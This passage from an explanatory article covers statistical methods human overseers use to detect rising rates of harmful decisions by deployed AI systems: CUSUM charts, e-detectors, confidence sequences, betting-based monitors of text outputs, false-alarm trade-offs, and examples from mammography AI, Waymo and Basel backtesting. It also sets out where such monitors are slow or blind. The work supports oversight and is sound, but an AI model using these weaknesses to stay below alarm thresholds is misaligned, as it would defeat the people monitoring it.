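The score is positive on days with 110 or more harmful decisions and negative on the rest. Wald's test adds up the daily scores and stops when the total rises above an upper limit, which supports a rate of 120 a day, or falls below a lower limit, which supports 100. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent and identically distributed.

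A monitor cannot use this test directly, because it does not know when to start. The average score at the baseline is 100 × 0.1823 − 20 = −1.77. If the overseer began adding on day 1 and the rate rose after 100 quiet days, the total would by then have sunk to about −177, and climbing back to an alarm would take more than three months. Page's method amounts to starting a fresh test every day and sounding the alarm as soon as any of them reaches the upper limit. The overseer does not need to keep all these tests, because the largest of their totals follows a simple rule:

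W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t), with W_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when W_t reaches a chosen level h. Resetting W_t to zero discards the quiet period, so earlier good behaviour never offsets new harm. In the invented run below, the rate rises from 100 to 120 after the fourth day and h is 6.9.

| Day | Harmful decisions | Score | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −1.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | −3.04 | 0 |
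| 3 | 112 | +0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98 | −2.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 117 | +1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 124 | +2.61 | 3.94 |
| 7 | 113 | +0.60 | 4.54 |
| 8 | 128 | +3.34 | 7.88 (alarm) |

No single day exceeded 130, so a Shewhart chart would still have been silent.

The level of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least about 1,000 days. While the rate stays at 100, the probability ratio averages exactly 1, so multiplying the ratios day after day is like making a series of fair bets. A bettor who starts with 1 unit in such bets has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. A new test starts each day, and Lorden proved that the average time until one of them gives a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 days.

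The delay follows from Wald's identity. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) uses it to show that a running total takes roughly h / g days to reach a high level h, where g is its average daily gain. At the new rate, the average gain is 120 × 0.1823 − 20 = 1.88 a day, so the delay is about 6.9 / 1.88 = 3.7 days. To look for a rise to 105, the overseer uses the score X·ln(1.05) − 5. Its average gain after the change is 105 × 0.04879 − 5 = 0.123 a day, so the delay is 56 days.

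These figures are first approximations. Because counts arrive once a day and the total usually jumps past 6.9, the true average delay for a rise to 120 is a little over four days. The guarantee on false alarms understates the interval between them, which is roughly 5,000 days for the chart aimed at 120 and nearly 15,000 for the one aimed at 105. An overseer could therefore lower h until the CUSUM gives false alarms as often as the 130 limit, once in about 586 days. With a standard correction for the overshoot, the required h is about 4.8 for the first chart and 3.8 for the second.

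| True rate after the change | Limit of 130 on single days | CUSUM, h = 6.9 | CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval as the 130 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.9 days | 3.7 days | about 3 days |
| 105 | 126 days | 56 days | about 27 days |

Each row uses a chart aimed at that row's rate, and a chart aimed at the wrong rate can be slow to detect a change. If the overseer expects 120 and the rate rises only to 105, the average score is 105 × 0.1823 − 20 = −0.86. The total then keeps falling back to zero and reaches 6.9 only through a chance run of high counts, which takes about six months on average, longer than the Shewhart chart takes. The Shewhart chart is also slightly faster after a very large jump. At 150 a day, the single-day limit takes about 1.1 days on average, compared with about 1.4 for the CUSUM aimed at 120. An overseer who worries about both kinds of change can run both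 charts, but will get more false alarms.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No rule gives the shortest average delay for every possible change point, so calling one rule the best requires a criterion. In 1971 Lorden proposed comparing rules by their worst-case delay, taken over every possible change point and every possible series of counts before it. By this criterion, the best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules whose false-alarm interval is at least γ. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains the worst-case delay as the longest average delay, guaranteed whatever the data looked like before the change. For a CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the running total at zero when the change comes.

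Lorden proved that as γ grows, the worst-case delay of any rule is at least about ln(γ)/I, where I is the average daily gain in the score after the change. He also proved that Page's CUSUM achieves this bound. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that for any false-alarm interval, not just long ones, no rule has a smaller worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose alarm level gives exactly that interval.

Because h grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed interval between false alarms, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Raising the interval from 1,000 days to 10,000 raises h from 6.9 to 9.2, and the delay in detecting a rise to 120 goes from 3.7 days to 4.9.

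Both theorems assume that the observations are independent, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that the overseer knows the distribution before and after it. When the new rate is unknown, the overseer can test each day for whichever rate best fits the recent counts. Lorden showed that this chart, which takes more computation, also attains the best possible delay in the limit of rare false alarms. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the delay criterion may be unsuitable when a change is brief and an alarm after it has ended is of little use, as when an operator withdraws a harmful software update after two days. A gradual rise in the rate breaks the assumption that the change is sudden, and a later section covers this case.

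Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for deployed AI. Xie suggests that for language models it may be more relevant to define a change as a shift in each score's distribution given everything that came before it. Lorden's and Moustakides' theorems in their original form do not show which rule is best under that definition.

### Excess outcomes before the alarm

The delay in days matters less to the people affected than the amount of harm done in the meantime. This is easy to work out for a CUSUM. Suppose the baseline is λ₀ harmful decisions a day and the rate rises by a proportion r, so that the new rate is (1 + r)λ₀. The score for a day is X·ln(1 + r) − rλ₀, and its average after the change is

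I = (1 + r)λ₀·ln(1 + r) − rλ₀ = λ₀·[(1 + r)·ln(1 + r) − r]

The delay is about h/I days, and each of those days brings rλ₀ excess outcomes. Multiplying the two cancels λ₀:

Excess outcomes ≈ r·h / [(1 + r)·ln(1 + r) − r]

When r is small, the expression in brackets is close to r²/2, so the formula reduces to about 2h/r. With h = 6.9, it gives the following.

| Rise in the rate | Excess outcomes before the alarm |
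|---|---|
| 5% | 280 |
| 20% | 73 |
| 50% | 32 |
| 100% | 18 |

A smaller rise does more harm in total before anyone notices, because the delay in detection grows faster than the daily harm shrinks. A 1% rise would cause nearly 1,400 excess harms over almost four years. The figures for 50% and 100% rises are smaller than a single day's excess, so they apply only if the overseer counts more than once a day. With daily counts, a doubling causes at least 100 excess harms before the first total comes in.

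The baseline λ₀ does not appear in the formula, so a larger system detects the same percentage rise sooner, but after the same number of excess harmful outcomes. Suppose the system makes 10,000,000 decisions a day instead of 1,000,000, of which 1,000 are normally harmful. A 20% rise now adds 200 harmful decisions a day and the score gains 18.8 a day, so the alarm comes after about nine hours instead of 3.7 days. At 200 a day, that is still 73 excess outcomes, because each harmful decision provides the same amount of evidence as before and the alarm requires the same total.

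More traffic can make the excess slightly larger. To raise the alarm after nine hours, the overseer has to count hourly, so h = 6.9 guarantees an interval of 1,000 hours instead of 1,000 days. Guaranteeing 1,000 days, or 24,000 hours, requires h = ln(24,000) = 10.1, which raises the excess for a 20% rise from 73 to about 107.

Clustering raises the number of excess harmful decisions before an alarm much more. If every fault produces four harmful decisions, the faults are the independent events. About 73 excess faults will occur before the alarm, causing about 290 excess harmful decisions. An operator can reduce this number by making the counts more informative, for example by removing false classifier flags. Otherwise the overseer can accept more false alarms or limit how much harm each decision can do.

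### A trial on mammograms

Few operators of medical AI seem to use any such chart. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. However, FDA researchers have tested the CUSUM on an algorithm that looks for breast cancer (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*). They used an algorithm that had won a Radiological Society of North America competition, and 12,800 mammography exams of women known not to have cancer.

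The researchers monitored specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that the model correctly classifies as cancer-free. In each simulated run, the model read 100 exams a day for 60 days. For the next 60 days, the researchers filtered the exams to remove visual noise before the model read them, as a clinic might after changing its software. The filter raised average specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different random selections of exams.

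Their chart is Page's rule for a measurement instead of a count, with one running total for rises and another for falls:

S_high(t) = max(0, S_high(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − K)

S_low(t) = max(0, S_low(t−1) + μ₀ − K − x_t)

Here x_t is the day's specificity, μ₀ is the baseline average, and K is an allowance that the chart subtracts every day so that small fluctuations do not accumulate. K is usually half the change the overseer wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold H. The results below give K and H in standard deviations of the daily specificity.

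| Allowance K | Alarm level H | Average delay | Estimated false-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

With a suitable setting, the chart detected a change of four percentage points in about four days and gave a false alarm roughly once in three years. Each run had only 60 days before the change, so the researchers estimated the interval between false alarms by dividing the total number of days at risk by the number of false alarms. The longest estimate, 14,979 days, is uncertain because it rests on about four false alarms in about 60,000 days at risk. The test also involved only one abrupt change, which was an improvement. It did not cover missed cancers because the data contained too few cancers to monitor the model's ability to find them.

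Two further simulations by Prathapan and colleagues are more worrying, because their false-alarm intervals differed greatly even though their detection delays were similar. In both, a performance measure fell from an average of 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05. The daily figures followed a normal distribution in one simulation. In the other, they were the measured AUC of a small neural network, a score for how well it separates two classes. The chart with K = 0.6 and H = 5 had delays of 37 days with the normal data and 39 with the network, but false-alarm intervals of 1,251 and 474 days. With K = 1 and H = 5, the intervals were 62,519 and 9,935 days. False alarms come from rare extreme runs, so the interval depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, which an overseer usually knows least about.

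Prathapan and colleagues note another limitation: the chart needs an initial period of normal operation to establish its average and standard deviation. An ordinary error in the estimated average can make false alarms much more frequent. If an overseer of the invented system estimates the baseline from 30 days of counts, the estimate has a standard error of 1.8, so it could easily come out at 98 instead of 100. A chart designed to detect a 5% rise would then give a false alarm about once a year, instead of once in several decades with the correct baseline.

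### Checking continuously without a known distribution

Over the past decade, statisticians have developed methods whose guarantees hold without a known distribution and however often the overseer checks the data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, by contrast, has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the overseer calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. An overseer who recalculates it every day and raises an alarm the first time it excludes the baseline will eventually raise one even if the rate hasn't changed, because each day adds another chance of error.

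A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, for as long as the monitoring continues. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary intervals, which have a 95% chance of being right at each time considered separately. The intervals in a confidence sequence have to be wider, but the overseer can check them at any moment and stop whenever the result seems clear. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs such sequences under weak assumptions about the data, with widths that shrink to zero, and shows that they generalise Wald's sequential test.

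Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how to turn this into an alarm for a deployed model. The overseer first calculates an upper bound U on the model's error rate from reference data. As new results arrive, a confidence sequence supplies a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the deterioration the overseer is willing to tolerate. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires the measure of error to have known limits, as a rate between 0 and 1 does, and the observations to be independent, but it needs no particular distribution. Schirmer and colleagues extend it to models that keep adjusting themselves after release, where nobody knows the correct answers, by using the model's own uncertainty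 as a substitute for its errors. That works only if the uncertainty still tends to be higher on the cases the model gets wrong.

This alarm uses the average rate since deployment, so it is slow to detect a late change. If the invented system makes 100 harmful decisions a day for 100 days and then 120 a day, the average ten days later is still only 101.8. The alarm suits an overseer who wants to know whether the system has done more harm overall than its operator promised. To detect a recent change, the overseer needs a method that discards older data, as Page's does when it resets.

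Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine that feature with the weaker assumptions. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence M that satisfies one condition while nothing has changed: at whatever time τ the overseer chooses to stop, using any rule based on the data so far,

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

In gambling terms, the overseer stakes one unit each day on a bet that the system has changed, and M is the total winnings. If the system has not changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so M cannot on average exceed the total staked, which equals the number of days elapsed. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, the average time until a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 days. The argument does not assume independence or any particular distribution, such as the Poisson.

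Shin and colleagues give two ways to run the game. If L_t is the factor by which day t's result multiplies every stake, then

M_t = L_t·(M_{t−1} + 1) adds up the winnings of all the bets, and

M_t = L_t·max(M_{t−1}, 1) follows the most successful one.

With L_t = 1.2^X·e^(−20), the natural logarithm of the second version equals Page's chart whenever the total is above zero, and the alarm limit of 1,000 becomes 6.9. They recommend the first version when the distribution is unknown, because at the same limit it never raises an alarm later than the second and has the same guarantee.

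For a daily count, one very cautious choice is L_t = X_t/100. The guarantee then requires only that the expected number of harmful decisions each day, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 100, so harmful decisions may arrive in clusters of any size. But this choice makes detection slow. A rise to 120 increases the winnings by only about 20% a day, and if it happens on the first day, the alarm takes about four weeks, compared with about four days for the Poisson version. The overseer can bet more aggressively by assuming more, for instance that the count never falls below 60 a day.

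E-detectors also help an overseer who does not know how large a rise to expect. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the overseer can run versions aimed at rises of 5%, 20% and 50% and sound the alarm when their average reaches 1,000. At worst, one of the three has to reach 3,000 by itself. This raises the alarm level from 6.9 to 8.0 on the logarithmic scale and lengthens the approximate delay in detecting a rise to 120 only slightly, from 3.7 days to 4.3.

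Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game's points difference exceeded 80, and looked for a change in the average points difference from −1 or worse to better than +1. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team in 2014. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the overseer cannot specify normal behaviour and only wants to know whether behaviour has changed.

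### Betting on unstructured outputs

All of these methods need a number to monitor, and an AI system that writes text produces no obvious number. The overseer could choose a score in advance, such as the share of replies that contain a refusal, but a narrow score misses unexpected changes and a broad one responds weakly to every change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that keeps revising what it measures.

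Before each new text arrives, the program studies the earlier ones and chooses a function f_t that it expects to be higher after the change than before. It then applies f_t to the new text and to a calibration set, a small collection of texts from normal operation. The return on the bet is the difference:

r_t = f_t(new text) − average of f_t over the calibration set

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})·(1 + 0.5·r_t)

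If nothing has changed, the new text resembles the calibration set and the return averages about zero, whatever f_t the program chooses. The program can therefore base f_t on any earlier data except the calibration set, as long as it chooses f_t before processing the text it will bet on.

Suppose f_t is 1 if a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere and 0 otherwise, and 52% of reviews normally mention it. A review that mentions it multiplies the winnings by 1.24 and a review that doesn't multiplies them by 0.74, so the bet slowly loses money at the normal rate. If the rate rises to 88%, the winnings grow by about 17% per review and reach 1,000 after about 30 reviews.

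Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment without telling the program what would change. In one version, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) summarised the past reviews in key phrases, looked for phrases that had become more common, and proposed yes-or-no questions to bet on. Another version trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. An ensemble averaged the two. For comparison, the researchers ran monitors with a fixed score, including one based on a written description of the true change.

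The language-model version detected the change in the reviews fastest, and soon produced questions such as whether the review mentioned the restaurant's ambience. It was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor built from the actual difference between the two sets of reviews. The monitor with the written description was slow, perhaps because the description poorly matched how real reviewers write. Two similar tests used photographs of birds. Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% of the images in one, and white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in the other. The ensemble was fastest in both, followed by the language-model version.

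The final test used real data from an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The vendor had updated the model for the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, in February 2026 without giving details. Zhou and colleagues monitored doctors' edits to drafts from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones, and this time the ensemble and the embedding version were the fastest. The language-model version was slower, but the hospital's AI team found it more useful because its questions described the change. For the questions about unnecessary content, the average share of notes with a "yes" answer fell from 79% to 60%. Many rheumatologists had independently reported that the new drafts were better organised and had less superfluous material. Monitoring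 one stream of notes this way cost about $14 in language-model fees.

The guarantee against false alarms is weaker here than for an ordinary e-detector. It is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, and it assumes independent observations. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough, but 10 were too few when the target interval was very long. The researchers did not test the language-model version on streams without a change. They argue that it must behave like the other versions because it differs only in how it chooses its features. That is plausible as long as the language model stays the same, but an unannounced update to it could look like a change in the notes.

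The experiments also involved changes that affected a large share of the outputs, whereas harm in the invented system is rare. Thirty calibration examples from that system would almost certainly contain no harmful decision, so they could not establish a baseline of one in 10,000. Even with the correct baseline, a bet of 0.5 on each harmful decision is the right size for a rise to 150 a day but would lose on average against a rise to 120. A false-alarm interval of 1,000 observations, which is long for a clinic, would last less than two minutes at a million decisions a day. An overseer might use this method on a small daily sample to discover new kinds of behaviour, and a CUSUM on the full count to track the harms already on the list.

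## Setting the threshold

With any detection method, the overseer has to choose how often to tolerate a false alarm. False alarms use up investigators' time and may put a useful system out of service, while late alarms allow more excess outcomes to occur.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

Suppose false alarms come every A days on average and each costs F. A real change happens about once every T days, costs c for each day that nobody notices it, and takes D days to detect. If real changes are rare, the average cost per day is about

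F/A + c·D/T

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. A higher limit increases both A and D, so it lowers one cost and raises the other. For a CUSUM, the running total of evidence, D grows with the logarithm of A, and the total cost is lowest when

A = F·I·T/c

where I is the average daily gain in evidence after the change.

If harmful decisions rise from 100 to 120 a day, I is 1.88. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000, each harmful decision costs $1,000 and a rise like this happens once in 1,000 days. The 20 extra harmful decisions a day then make c $20,000 a day, and the best interval between false alarms is 4,700 days. The CUSUM with an alarm level of 6.9 gives an interval close to this.

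| False-alarm interval | Detection delay | Cost of false alarms per day | Cost of delay per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 days | 3.0 days | $106 | $60 | $166 |
| 4,700 days | 4.2 days | $11 | $84 | $95 |
| 47,000 days | 5.4 days | $1 | $108 | $109 |

Setting the interval between false alarms ten times too short increases the loss by 75% over the best setting, compared with only 15% for an interval ten times too long. An overseer who is unsure of the figures should therefore lean towards fewer false alarms, at least when using a CUSUM to look for sudden changes of this size.

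People will often dispute the figures. An operator that pays $100 in compensation for each harmful decision might use that as the cost, which would give an interval of 47,000 days. The people harmed would presumably choose a higher cost and a shorter interval. This tenfold disagreement changes the delay by little more than a day for a 20% rise but by nearly three weeks for a 5% rise, so who sets the limit matters more when the rise is smaller.

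### Has the rate changed, or is it too high?

An overseer can use a threshold to judge whether the rate has changed or whether it is above an acceptable level. Dolin and colleagues treat these as separate tests for medical AI. The first asks whether the data have the same distribution as before. If they do not, the second asks whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ and M₁ are the system's performance before and after, and τ is the largest drop that would be clinically tolerable.

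As well as checking for changes in the rate, the overseer needs a limit that does not depend on the system's past. Suppose a regulator allows the invented system at most 150 harmful decisions a day. A rise from 100 to 120 would be acceptable. A second system that has made 160 a day since its release would be unacceptable, but Dolin and colleagues' sequence would miss it, because the sequence first tests for a change and then measures the drop from earlier performance.

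With enough traffic, even trivial changes in the rate become statistically obvious. Suppose a system normally makes 10,000 harmful decisions a day, with a standard deviation of 100 for the daily count and about 550 for the monthly count. If the rate rises by 2%, the excess after a month is 6,000, or about 11 standard deviations. The overseer can be sure that something has changed, but may still reasonably leave the system running while someone investigates.

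A threshold based on an acceptable rate also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the limit is 150 harmful decisions a day, a system exactly at the limit would produce 4,500 over 30 days, with a standard deviation of 67. With a margin of three standard deviations, an overseer who must show that the rate is too high needs a count above 4,701, or 157 a day, while an operator who must show that the rate is acceptable needs a count below 4,299, or 143 a day. If the true rate is 150 a day, the side with the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it.

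### Two hundred metrics at once

Most overseers watch more than one rate. Refusals, complaints and classifier flags, each divided by region and product, could easily make 200 metrics. Suppose the overseer checks all of them daily against limits three standard deviations above their baselines. A normally distributed metric exceeds such a limit by chance on 0.135% of days, so the number of false alarms in a year is

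200 × 365 × 0.00135 ≈ 99

If two real problems arise during the year and the overseer catches both, about 2% of the alarms are real. Investigators who find nothing 98% of the time will probably stop looking very hard.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of metrics. This puts each metric's limit 4.35 standard deviations above its baseline, or at about 143 for a baseline of 100. On the same normal approximation, the 200 metrics together give one false alarm every two years. But a rise from 100 to 120 in one metric takes about 55 days to cross the limit, instead of six.

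The same correction has a much smaller effect on a CUSUM. Making each chart's false-alarm interval 200 times longer adds ln(200), or 5.3, to its alarm level. This delays detection of a rise to 120 by 2.8 days and of a rise to 105 by 43 days.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It starts from each metric's p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing has changed. The overseer ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

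p_k ≤ k·α/200

and raises an alarm for the k metrics with the smallest p-values. With a target α of 10%, one metric alone needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but ten metrics that move together need only 0.005.

Repeating this procedure every day still produces too many false alarms. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and if the metrics are independent, the procedure raises at least one alarm on 10% of such days. This means about 36 days with false alarms in a year with two real problems.

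Online methods instead treat all the tests, day after day, as one sequence. In a simple version, the overseer raises an alarm on test j if its p-value is at most α_j, and chooses these levels so that

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t ≤ α · max(1, R_t)

where R_t is the number of alarms so far. Until the second alarm, the overseer has a total of 0.1 to spend. Spread evenly over the first year's 73,000 tests, that gives a limit of about 147 for a baseline of 100, and a rise to 120 would typically take more than three months to cross it. Each alarm after the first adds another 0.1. The method therefore becomes more sensitive when many things are going wrong and less sensitive during a long quiet period, which is awkward for an overseer whose main worry is a rare failure after years of good behaviour.

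Dolin and colleagues point to two more advanced procedures, SAFFRON and e-BH. SAFFRON deducts nothing from the error budget for tests with small p-values, for example below 0.5, and at that setting deducts twice as much for the others. When nearly all the metrics are normal, the two effects cancel, so SAFFRON would help little with two real problems a year. The e-BH procedure replaces p-values with betting winnings like those of an e-detector, except that the overseer stakes one unit once instead of every day. With 200 metrics and a 10% target, one metric alone has to reach 2,000 to be flagged, while ten together have to reach 200 each. The procedure is guaranteed to meet the target even if the metrics are related, which matters because one faulty update can move dozens of them.

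For large jumps, checking the metric again the next day may be better than any of these corrections. Suppose investigators act only if a metric that passes 130 also passes 120 the next day. An unchanged metric passes 120 on about 2.3% of days, so the 99 false alarms fall to about two a year, and roughly half of the remaining alarms are real. If the rate has jumped to 150, waiting the extra day allows another 50 excess outcomes.

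### When counts vary more than Poisson

The limit of 130 assumes that the daily count has a standard deviation of 10. If the standard deviation is actually 20, perhaps because each fault causes four harmful decisions, 130 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline, and the count will exceed it by chance about once every 15 days. Restoring the margin of three standard deviations requires a limit of 160. If the average then rose to 150 a day, the count would take about three days to exceed the limit instead of one.

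Extra variation can come from clusters of failures or from changes in the underlying rate, for example with the day of the week or the news. If the underlying rate varies by about 17% from day to day, the standard deviation is again 20. Both causes produce the same standard deviation at this volume, but daily swings matter more as traffic grows. At ten times the traffic, with 1,000 harmful decisions a day, clusters of four give a standard deviation of 63, or 6% of the mean. Daily swings of 17% give 176, or 18% of the mean, because every decision on a given day shares the same swing. With these daily swings, an unchanged system would exceed the Poisson limit of 1,095 every three or four days.

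The overseer should first remove any predictable variation, such as a weekly pattern, and then estimate the standard deviation from a reference period instead of assuming the Poisson value. Thirty days of data are not really enough, because they could give an estimate of 15 when the true standard deviation is 20. The resulting limit of 145 would give a false alarm about every 80 days instead of every two years.

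A fault during the reference period does more damage. Suppose the system made 100 harmful decisions a day for 23 of the 30 days and 150 a day for the other seven. The average would be 112 and the standard deviation about 24, which puts the limit at 183. If the fault came back, the overseer would almost never get an alarm. Someone therefore has to examine the unusual days in the reference period before using it to set a limit.

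### Outcomes too rare to have a rate

Some outcomes are so severe and so rare that the overseer hopes never to observe one. If each decision independently causes a catastrophe with probability p, the chance of none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n decisions without a catastrophe, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. If a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and goes a year without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year.

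The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. American drivers were having about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles when RAND published *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). According to that paper, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

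Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting a bound on it. To know the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take nearly nine billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock found in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock, as quoted by the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

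The mileage no longer looks impossible. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so Waymo would have passed 275 million within days or weeks. But 275 million miles are enough only if they include no fatalities. The same confidence requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The human rate includes deaths where another driver was to blame, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too. It should also account for robotaxis driving different roads from the average American.

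Differences in the rate of less severe outcomes can be detected much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference of nearly ten standard deviations. Human drivers would have caused about half a death over the same distance, so a count of deaths would have provided almost no evidence of a difference. However, a system with few minor crashes could still be unusually prone to fatal ones.

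Evidence from before deployment can also help. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. It frames the question as how much driving adds to the confidence justified by developers' many earlier precautions. Suppose a car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate. Driving 100 million miles without a death would raise engineers' confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 98%, or from 50% to 87%. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, as the post acknowledges, and an overseer may have little reason to accept the operator's figure.

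For the most severe outcomes, the sensible limit is one event. If the overseer tolerates a catastrophe at most once in ten years, a single one in the first year is surprising enough to justify stopping the system. A limit on events that could lead to a catastrophe is better still. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. An overseer can count illegal passes without waiting for a car to hit a child. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California regulators likewise acted in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, despite its low overall crash rate.

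### The Basel traffic-light test

Banking has a long-standing threshold with published error rates. A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs to hold against trading losses. For each day, the model gives an amount that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

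The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) puts a yearly count of up to four exceptions in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published the probability of each kind of mistake. The figures below come from its calculations, which assume that exceptions are independent.

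| Limit for rejecting a model | Accurate model fails | Model with 2% exceptions passes | Model with 3% exceptions passes | Model with 5% exceptions passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

The Committee rejected a single threshold because no limit in the table keeps both kinds of mistake rare. A green result leads to no penalty. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone is presumed to need more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is automatic, except in extraordinary circumstances. These could include the clustering problem again, where a sudden shift in the markets causes many exceptions at once.

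The penalties also rise with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version of the rule, multiplies the model's risk figure by 1.50 in the green zone. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.70, nine raise it to 1.92, and ten or more raise it to 2.00. The 1996 multipliers rose by the same proportion, from 3 to 4. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says the increase should roughly make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%, and if losses are normally distributed, the 99% figure is about 14% larger than the 98% figure.

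The current rule also counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce the loss or the model's figure. A bank therefore can't improve its record by losing data, though it may still under-report its risk in other ways. An overseer of AI could do the same by counting a day with no outcome data as a day over the limit.

The test's main weakness is that it counts so few events. A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of staying green for the year. Even if the rate jumps to 5%, it could take 100 trading days to collect five exceptions. The overseer of the invented AI system has many more events to count. With the Committee's probability boundaries, 95% and 99.99%, a daily count with a baseline of 100 would enter the yellow zone at 117 and the red zone at 139. An unchanged system would reach yellow about one day in 20 and red about once in 20 years. The overseer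 could respond to yellow by reading more cases and to red by suspending the system.

The Basel standard still uses the three zones, though it now calls the middle one amber. The current version is part of a wider set of market-risk rules that countries have been slow to adopt. Canada and Japan have adopted them, and the EU will apply them from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Bank of England plans to apply its rules for internal models from January 2028. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said on December 1, 2026 that she expected a final vote that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

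Few banks may ever face the new version of the test. PRA's *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation by Britain's bank regulator, notes that a "surprisingly small number" of firms had been planning to use internal models. Wilkes's *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026) reports that risk managers expect proposed reforms to increase that number only slightly. Banks can instead use a standard formula, which usually requires them to hold more capital. An AI operator might similarly avoid a tripwire by moving its system into a category that the tripwire does not cover.

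### Fixing the limit and the response in advance

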